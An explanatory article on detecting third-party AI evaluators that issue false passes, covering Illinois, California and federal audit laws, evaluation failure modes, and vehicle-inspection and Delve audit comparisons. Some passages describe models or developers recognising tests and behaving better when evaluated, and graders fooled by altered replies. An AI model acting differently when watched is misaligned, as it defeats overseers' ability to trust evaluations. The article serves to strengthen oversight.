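# How to detect third-party AI evaluators that pass systems they should fail

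## Who evaluates AI systems and who checks the evaluators

A third-party AI evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI system, or audits the company that built it, and reports the result. Until recently, this work was done under voluntary agreements in which a developer let an outside group test a new model before release, then published some of the findings. In 2026 legislatures began to write it into law. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, California will register AI auditors by 2029, and a bill in Congress would license the organisations that assess the very largest companies.

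The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by a digital-rights group, lists fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise among the possible advantages of outside evaluators over purely internal review. But an outside evaluator can also issue a false pass, which is a passing result for a system that a properly conducted test would have failed. It may have tested carelessly or reported tests it never ran, and the published report can look the same either way. Telling the difference is the job of an overseer, meaning a public agency, accreditation body or other authority that checks evaluators. The number of AI evaluators is growing, but they have hardly any overseers so far.

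### What an evaluation consists of

Suppose that before releasing a chatbot, a developer hires an evaluator to find out whether the chatbot will help people break into computer networks.

The evaluator and the developer first agree on which model version to test, meaning one labelled copy of the trained model together with its settings. A product name is not specific enough, because a developer may run several versions under one name, with different hidden instructions and filters. The evaluator seldom has its own copy of the model. It usually sends questions over the internet to the developer's computers and trusts the developer that the version answering is the one the public will get.

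The evaluator then writes the test tasks, here 200 requests for help with an attack. Some are blunt, and others are disguised as homework or legitimate security work. The evaluator keeps them secret because a developer who had the list could train the model to refuse those 200 and little else. Software called a harness sends each request and saves the reply. The harness for a chatbot is a short program, but the harness for an AI agent that operates a computer by itself must also supply tools, an isolated machine to work on, and a budget of time and money. If the budget is too small, a capable agent can look harmless.

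The transcript is the saved record of what the evaluator asked and what the model did. A grader reads the transcripts and decides which replies count as help. A person can grade 200 replies, but for tens of thousands the grader is usually another AI model that follows written instructions, with people checking some of its decisions. Many replies are easy to grade, but some are harder, such as when the chatbot refuses to write the attack and then explains in general terms how such attacks work.

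Before the test, the parties agreed that the chatbot would pass if it helped with no more than 4 of the 200 requests (2%). The grader finds that it helped with 3 (1.5%), so it passes. The evaluator writes a report that names the version tested, describes the method, and gives the score and verdict. The developer publishes one paragraph of the report on launch day.

Even with everyone honest, that verdict could fairly easily have been different. If the grader had judged two borderline replies more strictly, the count would have been 5 and the chatbot would have failed. The result also depends on chance. By the binomial formula, a model that helps with 1.5% of such requests overall would exceed the 2% limit in about 18% of new sets of 200. There is also no agreed reason for choosing these 200 requests or a 2% limit. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is still very hard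 to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

Outsiders cannot see most of this chain. The public gets the report or a summary of it. The evaluator holds the transcripts, and the developer holds the model and may retire that version within the year. To check whether the pass was deserved, an overseer needs access to the transcripts or the model.

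### Model tests, company audits and the people who do them

The chatbot example is a test of a model, which differs from an audit of a company's practices, although people often call both "audits". Suppose the same developer has promised, in a published safety policy, to get an outside test for hacking misuse before every release and to have a senior committee read the results. An auditor of practices might never send the model a request, but would ask for the test report and the committee's minutes, interview some of the staff, and compare the dates with the release date.

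A model test can in principle be rerun if the same model version is still available. An audit depends more on judgement about documents and conversations, so a second auditor's disagreement is weaker evidence of a mistake than a different result from a repeated test. An audit can also miss a bad test, because the auditor may correctly confirm that the promised test took place and that the committee read the results, but never ask whether the test was any good.

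Several kinds of organisation evaluate AI systems in 2026, mostly by testing models. Non-profit and other specialist research groups test for particular dangers. METR, for example, studies how much AI agents can do without human help, and Apollo Research looks for deception. Government testers include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commercial firms such as Scale AI sell evaluations, and university groups maintain public test suites such as Stanford's HELM.

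For audits of practices, legislators seem to have accountants in mind at least as much as computer scientists. California's new law has a separate track for licensed accountants. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws, presents the big accounting firms as the model. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed because it had signed off on the accounts of the energy company Enron, to show that one fraud can destroy an auditor. The example is less reassuring than intended, because Andersen collapsed only after Enron had failed and the damage was done.

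### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require these audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large developers, but neither requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden.

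The duty falls on a "large frontier developer", which is a company that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The company must also publish a report with each new model, make no materially false statements about these matters, and hire a third party each year to audit its compliance.

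So the compulsory audit covers the company's practices. For outside tests of models, the company only has to disclose what it does. Its framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, and its report on each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by candidly stating that they took very little part.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also list the staff who did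 the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods used, and the kinds of information reviewed.

The access rules are the main obstacle to checking an auditor's work later. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read on the company's premises, and stop the auditor from keeping anything. An auditor working under those conditions could leave with very little for an overseer to examine. The Illinois General Assembly required the developer to keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but did not require the auditor to keep working papers. State officials receive a redacted copy.

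The Act's penalties also apply only to developers, who face up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failing to have the audit done is a violation. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply. Its whistleblower protections bind developers and cover their own risk staff, but not an auditor who sees a colleague invent a finding.

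### California: standards and a registry

California passed two bills to regulate AI auditors before requiring frontier developers to hire any. According to the Transparency Coalition, SB 813 has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to establish standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, as licensed or approved AI evaluators are often called. AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors, became law on 9 September 2026.

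The statutory text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the agency to open the registry and a misconduct reporting channel by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The definition is fairly narrow, covering only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registrants must list the California laws they work under, so an auditor who does only Illinois audits would appear not to need a California registration. A research group that tests a model's hacking skills out of scientific interest would not need one either.

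A registered auditor has more duties than one in Illinois. It must file its standard operating procedure, including the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or valid. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. Its report must disclose the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that it did not assess. It must keep the documents needed to show the basis of its results for at least 10 years, and may not retaliate against an employee who reports it. Earlier versions barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final text weakened this rule and bars individuals only from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

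Enforcement starts when the agency receives a report of a violation. The agency may then investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. If it finds a violation, it may refer the case to the Attorney General or remove the auditor from the registry. Before removing an auditor, it must give them written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. The state's Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about licensed accountants in good standing.

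The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a registry without standards is premature. The objection has some force, because AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and according to the Transparency Coalition, the only generally recognised framework for AI risk is a voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Supporters argue that the two laws belong together, with SB 813 supplying the standards and AB 1405 the registry. The legislature also moved the registry's opening from 2027, in earlier drafts, to 2029, which is a reasonable answer if the working groups finish the standards by then. But nothing in AB 1405 makes the registry wait for them, and if it opens without standards, a buyer would mostly learn from a registration that the auditor has paid a fee and filled in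 a form. The state must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, and legislators could take up a bill in early 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, goes furthest. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Representative Obernolte's office presents it as a single national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

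The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. In early September, its history on LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) showed no action beyond referral to two House committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month, with new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills cleared by committees over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. At the end of October, the Transparency Coalition still described federal law on the subject as something for the future. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes OpenAI's support for parts of the bill, in September, as the company's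 first for a federal mandate of this kind.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two layers. The lower layer is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own published framework. It is much like the Illinois version, often in the same words, and covers developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

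The upper layer applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. They would have to retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, which is harder than judging whether they kept their promises. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests, measures and methods. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and a responsible official would certify each report as accurate and complete. The organisation would keep its supporting materials for five years and hand them over unredacted on request.

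A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke an organisation's licence if it departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had approved turned out to be inadequately safe, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. This second ground is unusual because it makes the evaluator's licence depend on outcomes. It is also slow, since an accident may be the first sign of the failure.

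The bill forbids these organisations from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its enforcement section lists fines only for developers. It would also shield a licensed organisation from lawsuits over catastrophic losses, unless someone proves by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The main penalty it would face is losing its licence.

### Whether any of these laws tests the evaluator

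Overseers in other fields have three established ways to find false passes without waiting for a complaint. In an undercover test, the overseer submits an object with a known fault to an evaluator who does not know it is a check. In record analysis, the overseer searches stored results for patterns that genuine testing would rarely produce. In a back-check, someone independent repeats a sample of the evaluator's measurements.

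| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may do the work | Any competent third party without a financial interest | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Any competent third party for the annual audit; licensed organisations for the largest developers |
| How long the evaluator must keep its evidence | No duty | 10 years | 5 years, for licensed organisations |
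| What starts an inquiry into the evaluator | Nothing specified | A misconduct report | The Under Secretary's oversight of licences |
| Undercover tests | None | None | None |
| Record analysis | None | None | None, though officials may demand the supporting materials |
| Back-checks | None | None | Possible, at the Under Secretary's discretion |

Only section 5(h) of the federal bill comes close to requiring a back-check. It would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Such an assessment could work as a back-check, but the draft does not require the Under Secretary to use this power regularly or at random, or to have a different organisation repeat the work. The Under Secretary could comply by asking the original evaluator to look again, which would catch an honest mistake but probably not a dishonest report.

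Checks on evaluators could still be added where the statutes don't mention them. California's agency may write regulations to carry out AB 1405, the SB 813 working groups could include checks in their procedures, and the federal bill calls for detailed rules on overseeing licensees. The 10-year retention rule would give a California overseer records to search. For now, none of the three creates the standing body that some reformers have proposed to inspect AI auditors, and two of them depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem. The people best placed to notice are the evaluator's own staff and the client whose system passed.

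### Vehicle inspection as a comparison

Vehicle inspection has had this problem for decades. In many American states, a car must pass a regular safety or emissions test before its owner can register it or keep driving it. The state sets the test and the limits, and some states license private garages to do the inspections. In those states, the owner chooses the garage and pays it. A mechanic checks the brakes, or connects a device to the exhaust or diagnostic socket, and the garage issues the certificate. No official watches the inspection, so the state relies mainly on the record the garage sends in. The garage usually wants the customer to come back next year, which gives it a reason to pass the car.

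An AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor under the Illinois law is in much the same position as the car owner. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A state measures the same few properties on millions of cars, so it has a fixed standard for garages and many comparable records. AI evaluators examine a small number of models, using methods they partly invented themselves, and the models stay on the client's computers throughout. A state can also revoke the licence of a garage it catches cheating, but Illinois does not license AI auditors.

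## The ways an evaluation can pass a system that should fail

A garage can pass a car with excessive exhaust emissions because the mechanic misread the screen, skipped half the procedure, or tested a different car. The certificate looks the same in all three cases. An overseer needs to know which one happened, because retraining may prevent misreadings but won't stop anyone from swapping cars, and because each fault leaves different evidence.

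An evaluator can cause a false pass in five ways: honest error, lax evaluation, selective reporting, substitution and fabrication. The chatbot from the earlier example, which passes if it helps with at most 4 of 200 hacking requests, can illustrate all five.

### Honest error and lax evaluation

An honest error is a mistake that the evaluator did not intend and would correct if they discovered it. Suppose the connection to the developer's computers drops during the test and the harness saves 30 blank replies. A grader checking for help with hacking finds none, so all 30 count as refusals. Anyone who opens the transcripts can see what went wrong. Honest errors typically leave such evidence intact because nobody has tried to remove it.

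A bad chatbot can also pass by chance. One that helps with 3% of such requests overall is over the 2% limit, but would still pass about 28% of tests of this size. Strictly speaking, this isn't a false pass, because the evaluator did everything properly. A larger test would make such passes less likely.

In a lax evaluation, the evaluator runs the tests but puts in too little effort or uses its discretion to make a pass more likely. It might write 200 blunt requests that almost any chatbot would refuse, or give an AI agent ten minutes for a task that needs two hours. It might tell the grader to count only complete, working attack code as help. The evaluator can do all of this and still describe every choice accurately in its report.

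On a single test, an overseer often cannot tell laxity from honest error, because both can leave the same transcripts. Over many tests, honest mistakes should hurt clients roughly as often as they help them, while judgement calls bent in the client's favour only help. Some honest mistakes also help the client every time, however, as the blank replies would. Comparing the evaluator's choices with the plan it agreed before the test and with the settings it used for other clients is more useful. What the evaluator did after learning of a fault is also good evidence, since the error is no longer honest if it knew about the blanks and published the pass anyway.

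### Selective reporting, substitution and fabrication

Selective reporting means running real tests and leaving out the ones that went badly. If an evaluator tests the chatbot that helps with 3% of requests on three fresh sets of 200 and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises from 28% to about 63%. Every number in the report is correct, but the reader does not learn about the other two attempts. An evaluator can also drop a whole subject, for instance by testing for hacking, fraud and weapons advice and then publishing results for only the two subjects that went well.

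An evaluator can run a test several times and report only a run that the system passed. The transcripts behind the published result will not reveal the other runs, so the overseer needs a count of all of them, which it could get from the developer's server logs or the evaluator's bills. If the logs show 600 requests and the report accounts for 200, the evaluator should explain the other 400. The explanation may be innocent, because evaluators run trial tests to get their software working. A plan filed in advance that states which run will count removes most of the doubt. A developer that publishes only the one favorable paragraph of a critical report also misleads the public, but in that case the evaluator has not issued a false pass.

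Substitution means testing one object and recording the result under the name of another, as garages in Mexico City did with clean "donor cars". An AI evaluator could run the 200 requests on an older, more cautious version of the chatbot and name the new version in its report. Everything in the report except the version name would be accurate, including the transcripts, the score and the number of requests.

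To detect this, an overseer has to establish which version produced the replies. It can look at the version label that the developer's servers returned with each reply, check which versions were running on the test dates, or repeat some of the requests on the named version. A model's replies vary from run to run, so one different answer is weak evidence, but a fall in the refusal rate from 98% to 80% would be hard to explain by chance. Here too the explanation may be innocent. Some developers update a model without changing its name, so the evaluator's record may just be out of date.

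Fabrication means reporting the results of tests that nobody ran. It can be partial, as when an evaluator sends 50 requests and reports 200, fabricating 150 results. Supporting evidence is easy to fake, because another chatbot can write 150 plausible refusals in a few minutes. An overseer cannot rule out fabrication by asking to see transcripts alone. It needs records that the evaluator does not control, such as the developer's server logs or a cloud company's invoices. If complete logs show no traffic on the test dates, that is close to decisive evidence of fabrication. But the developer holds the logs and wanted the system to pass, so it has a motive to alter them. An audit of company practices may leave no logs, but the overseer can ask the staff whom the auditor claims to have interviewed whether the interviews took place.

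### AI models as graders

An AI grader that overlooks failures can turn a fail into a pass without bad faith on anyone's part.

Suppose the chatbot actually helped with 6 of the 200 requests and so should fail. A grader that recognises only 4 of the 6, and makes no other mistakes, passes it. That grader judged 198 of 200 replies correctly, so the evaluator can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. The miss rate, which is the share of real failures that the grader labels safe, is more useful than accuracy, and here it is a third. Even a grader with a miss rate of a quarter would pass this chatbot about 47% of the time if its misses were independent.

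*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured how often commonly used AI judges miss harmful replies. Small changes such as a different writing style raised the miss rate on the same data by as much as 24 percentage points. When the researchers altered replies to fool the judges, some judges labelled every harmful reply safe. Models from different companies write differently, so an evaluator that uses the same judge to compare them may be stricter with one client than with another.

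Graders can also favour their own output. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied this using mathematics, factual knowledge and programming problems with known correct answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were better. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Reasoning at length before judging reduced the bias. This bias is a risk when an evaluator uses a developer's model to grade the same developer's chatbot.

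Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so their figures are a poor guide to how often a grader fails in 2026. An evaluator has to measure its own grader's error rate. It can ask people to regrade a sample of replies, or add transcripts with known failures to the set being graded. The sample must include replies that the grader marked safe, because rechecking only the flagged ones can't reveal failures that the grader missed.

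These measurements also help distinguish honest mistakes from laxity. An evaluator that measured and published its grader's miss rate but still reached a wrong verdict probably made an honest mistake. An evaluator was lax if it never measured that rate, or if it switched to a more lenient grader after seeing a failing score.

### Deception by the tested party

A manufacturer can also fool an evaluator who does everything right. Volkswagen, the standard example, sold diesel cars in the United States from the 2009 model year with software that recognised the official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software detected these conditions from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running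 time and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

A laboratory that tested one of these cars had the right car, followed the procedure and recorded a true reading. Doing the same test more carefully would not have revealed the excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University found them by fitting portable instruments to two Volkswagens and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit when tested on rollers. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

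A system with a defeat device passes every repeat of the official test but fails under ordinary use. When the evaluator is at fault, a competent repeat of the same test will usually expose the problem. The exception is a form of laxity in which the test is so easy that anything would pass, and detecting that requires a harder test.

An AI developer could recognise a test more easily than Volkswagen's cars did, because the evaluator's requests often come from a known account. The developer could send those requests to a safer version of the model, or add hidden instructions that the public version lacks. Models also sometimes recognise on their own that a request looks like a test. A model that behaves better when it does so would pass for much the same reason as the Volkswagens, possibly without anybody at the company intending it. An evaluator can look for both problems by disguising some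 requests as everyday use, sending them through ordinary customer accounts, and comparing the replies with those to its undisguised requests.

If a developer secretly swaps the version being tested, the records contain genuine transcripts under the wrong name, just as they would if the evaluator had made the swap. To tell the two cases apart, the overseer needs to find out who knew. Messages between the companies might show this, as might evidence of who chose the version and who recorded its name. If both companies knew, they colluded, and the overseer can no longer use the developer's logs to check the evaluator.

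### California's smog-check frauds

California's Bureau of Automotive Repair licenses the state's 8,000 or so smog inspection stations. Its *Smog Check Performance Report* (2026) lists the five most common ways of cheating the inspection, which depend closely on how the station tests the car. Cheaters supply different exhaust or a different gas when the station samples exhaust, and plug into something else when it reads a newer car's diagnostic socket.

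| Smog-check fraud | How it works | Possible AI equivalent | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean piping (model years before 2000) | The station samples the exhaust of a car known to pass and records the result for another car | The evaluator tests a safer model version than the one on sale and reports under the name of the version on sale | Good |
| Clean gassing (before 2000) | The station feeds a substitute gas into the analyser, alone or mixed with the car's exhaust | Someone adds a filter or hidden instruction for the test only, so that the score reflects the addition as well as the model | Partial: a filter is legitimate if customers get it too |
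| Clean plugging (1996 and later) | The station takes diagnostic data from a passing car, or from a simulator that generates passing readings | The harness collects replies from another model, or from a script that always refuses | Good |
| Clean tanking (before 1996) | The station tests a calibration tank or other stand-in instead of the car's own fuel tank | The evaluator checks a demonstration copy of one safeguard instead of the copy in service | Bad: most model tests cover the whole system, so there is seldom a separate part to swap |
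| Registration fraud (all cars) | Someone gives the motor vehicle department false information to avoid a required inspection | A developer understates its computing or revenue to stay below the threshold for an audit | Bad: no evaluator takes part, so there is no false pass |

Clean plugging is probably the closest match to AI evaluation, because in both cases the tester receives only data through a connection and has to trust that it comes from the right object. Using data from a second car is substitution, while using data from a simulator is closer to fabrication, since the readings describe no car. Recording a script's refusals as a model's replies would also be closer to fabrication.

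Whether clean gassing is cheating depends on who adds the filter and whether customers get it too. If customers get it, nobody has cheated, and the evaluator only needs to say that it tested the model with the filter on. If they don't, an evaluator that adds the filter has in effect tested a different product, and a developer that adds it without telling the evaluator is doing what Volkswagen did.

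The list covers fraud but not carelessness, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. According to the state's figures for 2024 and 2025, 14% of cars that had passed their smog check at the first attempt failed a roadside inspection within a year. The Bureau of Automotive Repair accepts that fraud and incompetence may contribute to the gap between station and roadside failure rates. But it also points to differences in the cars' ages and in the test procedures, to where and when the roadside tests took place, and to repairs that owners make just before an inspection. A failed repeat test is therefore a reason to investigate the station, but it isn't enough to identify what went wrong.

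### The Delve allegations

In 2026 a dispute over computer-security audits raised the same difficulty with written reports. The dispute involved Delve, a start-up that sells software to help companies through such audits. The best known of these audits is SOC 2, in which a licensed accountant examines a company's controls over its customers' data. A "Type II" report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period of months. Many business customers ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve after dropping out of MIT in 2023, and it quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

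In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, saying that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft reports had been open to the public, and that Delve was generating reports that auditors were supposed to write. Kaushik, the chief executive, admitted the leak but told clients that the claims about the audits were false. An anonymous client working with others then published an analysis of the leaked files in a post titled *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026).

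Of the 575 files, 494 were SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for a stock sentence about security software on employees' devices and found it in 493. The sentence is in the section where each company describes its own systems. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), an opinion article by the head of another software company, describes the finding as 493 nearly identical reports. One shared sentence doesn't show that the reports were nearly identical, although DeepDelver also found two other stock sentences, one of them ungrammatical, in nearly every file.

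The test results are more striking because the auditor has to write them. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and conclusions. Every report said that the company had lost no customers in the period, that no key people had significantly changed roles, and that the auditor could not test the handling of security incidents because there had been none. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in every report. Under a control about insurance, all 259 gave a result about cyber incidents.

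Some drafts contained the test results and the auditor's verdict before the clients had supplied a signature, a company description or a network diagram. In one spreadsheet row, somebody had typed "g" for the company's name and most other details, and the resulting draft still included an auditor's report. DeepDelver writes that the final reports matched the drafts apart from the auditor's digital signature.

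DeepDelver also alleges that Delve falsified evidence that auditors should have examined, by supplying minutes of board meetings that never took place and marking employees as having finished security training and background checks when they had done neither.

Delve denies faking anything. According to its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve provides a draft and gives auditors access to the evidence, and independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports. Delve attributes the shared wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that the auditors provide. It describes its ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that clients are responsible for reviewing and changing.

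In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences, stealing data and using it for a smear campaign, but also conceded that Delve had fallen short of its own standard while growing quickly. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered all active customers a free second audit, and halted any automation that interacted with auditors' work. A company might take these steps after fraud, after sloppy auditing, or just to calm worried customers.

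Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, dropped the company from its directory, The Tech reported on 9 April. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for accountants in the United States, addressed the wider problem in May with new guidance for accountants who review other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the guidance but does not name Delve. According to the guidance, looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's timetables look unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, reviewers may select several audits, often about five, from different partners and compare them.

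Under this guidance, audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are "nonconforming", meaning they materially break professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work. From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work. On 21 May, Chio described the allegations against Delve as denied and still unproven.

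### When a template is evidence of fabrication

A shared template does not prove fabrication, because an auditor can run real tests and record them on a standard form. Accountants were complaining about template reports before DeepDelver's post. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. O'Brien and the other accountants in the article worry mainly about rushed work and box-ticking, which would make these reports lax evaluations.

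What the shared text in the Delve files indicates depends on where it appears in a report. The client provides the system description, so if a client accepted a stock description it knew to be untrue, it deceived the auditor, much as Volkswagen deceived the laboratories. As Delve argues, shared test procedures are roughly what one would expect when clients adopt the same controls, though the AICPA would now treat identical procedures as a sign of substandard work.

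Shared results are much harder to explain innocently. If each of the 259 companies independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers during its audit period, the chance that none of them lost any would be about 1 in 600,000. So some of the statements that no customers left are almost certainly false. But nobody can tell from the text alone whether someone invented them or an auditor asked each client and accepted a careless answer.

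The early verdicts look worse still, but Delve says they were drafts. Printing "pass" on a form in advance is bad practice, and it becomes fabrication if the auditor signs the form without running the tests. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers, records of who opened the evidence and when, and a count of the drafts that changed from a pass to a fail. DeepDelver recalls Delve telling clients that it had never failed an audit. That is suspicious, but it could also be true of a firm that helps every client fix its problems before the audit.

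Identically worded test results would be fabrications if the records showed that the auditor signed without opening the evidence, but a lax evaluation if they showed that the auditor looked at it quickly. A single report can also contain several faults by different people, such as minutes that a client knew were false, an auditor's careless acceptance of them, and a result for a test that nobody ran. An overseer should therefore classify each test separately, rather than the report as a whole, and ask who knew what.

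An AI evaluator's reports may also share text for honest reasons, since the evaluator may describe the same method and use the same 200 requests for every client. Delve's customers included AI companies, but its reports dealt with data security rather than how a model behaves, so even if every allegation is true, this is not a case of a fabricated AI evaluation. An absence of public cases would not be good evidence that AI evaluators are honest. Outsiders could compare Delve's reports only because hundreds of them leaked at once, and an AI evaluator's transcripts normally stay on its own computers.

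## Why evaluators have reason to pass their clients

The usual argument for distrusting evaluators is that their clients choose and pay them. Clients want to pass, so a strict evaluator will lose work to a lenient one. The lenient one will seldom suffer for it, because false passes rarely come to light. Over the years, strict evaluators shrink or become more lenient, and evaluators as a group become more likely to pass their clients.

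This can happen without bribery. A garage that passes doubtful cars will keep more customers than one that doesn't, whatever its owner's motives. But any of the premises could be false. Clients might want accurate results, evaluators might earn more by failing people, or overseers might catch enough false passes to make leniency unprofitable. Vehicle inspection is a good place to check these premises because economists have had millions of test records to study.

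### Whether customers want a pass and reward it

Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found from records of individual inspections that customers could generally get inspectors to help them pass. This was despite garages having a reason to fail cars, since they could then sell the repairs. In California in the early 1990s, over 90% of cars that failed went back to the same firm for their second inspection, usually on the same day.

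Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, compared private inspections with roadside tests of about 2,500 cars a year that state officials stopped at random. The officials gained nothing from either result, and the drivers faced no penalty for failing. The paper concludes that, for similar cars, private inspectors' actions cut the share that failed from about 40% to about 20%. Some of that gap could come from owners who tuned up their cars before an appointment, since nobody prepares for a random roadside check.

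The gap disappeared for fairly new cars inspected at new-car dealers, which were no less likely to fail there than at the roadside. A warranty covered emission repairs on these cars, so failing cost the owner little. This is good evidence that inspectors respond to what the customer wants. But preparation could still explain part of the gap, because an owner with a warranty also has less reason to tune up the car before the inspection.

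Hubbard found that customers were also 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a firm about $98 a month in inspection revenue. *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, a working paper with the same 30% figure, puts the loss for an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month.

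A garage that fails a car often stands to lose more in future service and repairs than in inspection fees. New York fixed the price of an emissions test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere in the state, so a garage could not openly charge more for a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Its example is a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, which cost its owner over $2,200 a year in service and repairs, work on which gross margins are typically 50%.

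The Illinois ban on result-dependent fees leaves a similar gap, because an auditor can still hope to win next year's audit.

### What competition does to pass rates

If customers reward leniency, inspection stations with more rivals nearby should be more lenient. Bennett and colleagues tested this on all 28 million computer-based emissions inspections that New York's 11,423 stations carried out on ordinary petrol vehicles from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the area, the year, and the car's model, age and mileage. Since about 7% of cars failed, each additional rival led a station to pass roughly one in every 100 cars it would otherwise have failed.

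Cars in busy areas might differ in ways that the records don't show, but two further comparisons point to leniency. The sample included 442 stations that belonged to city governments, universities and utilities and tested only their own vehicles, so they had no customers to lose. These stations did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also had a larger effect on the cars that were easiest to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but the car then has to be driven for a while to complete its self-checks. New York accepted two incomplete self-checks on cars up to the 2000 model year and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes worked better on older cars.

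New stations responded to competition more than established ones did. They had few customers and could not attract more by lowering prices, so leniency was one of the few things they could offer.

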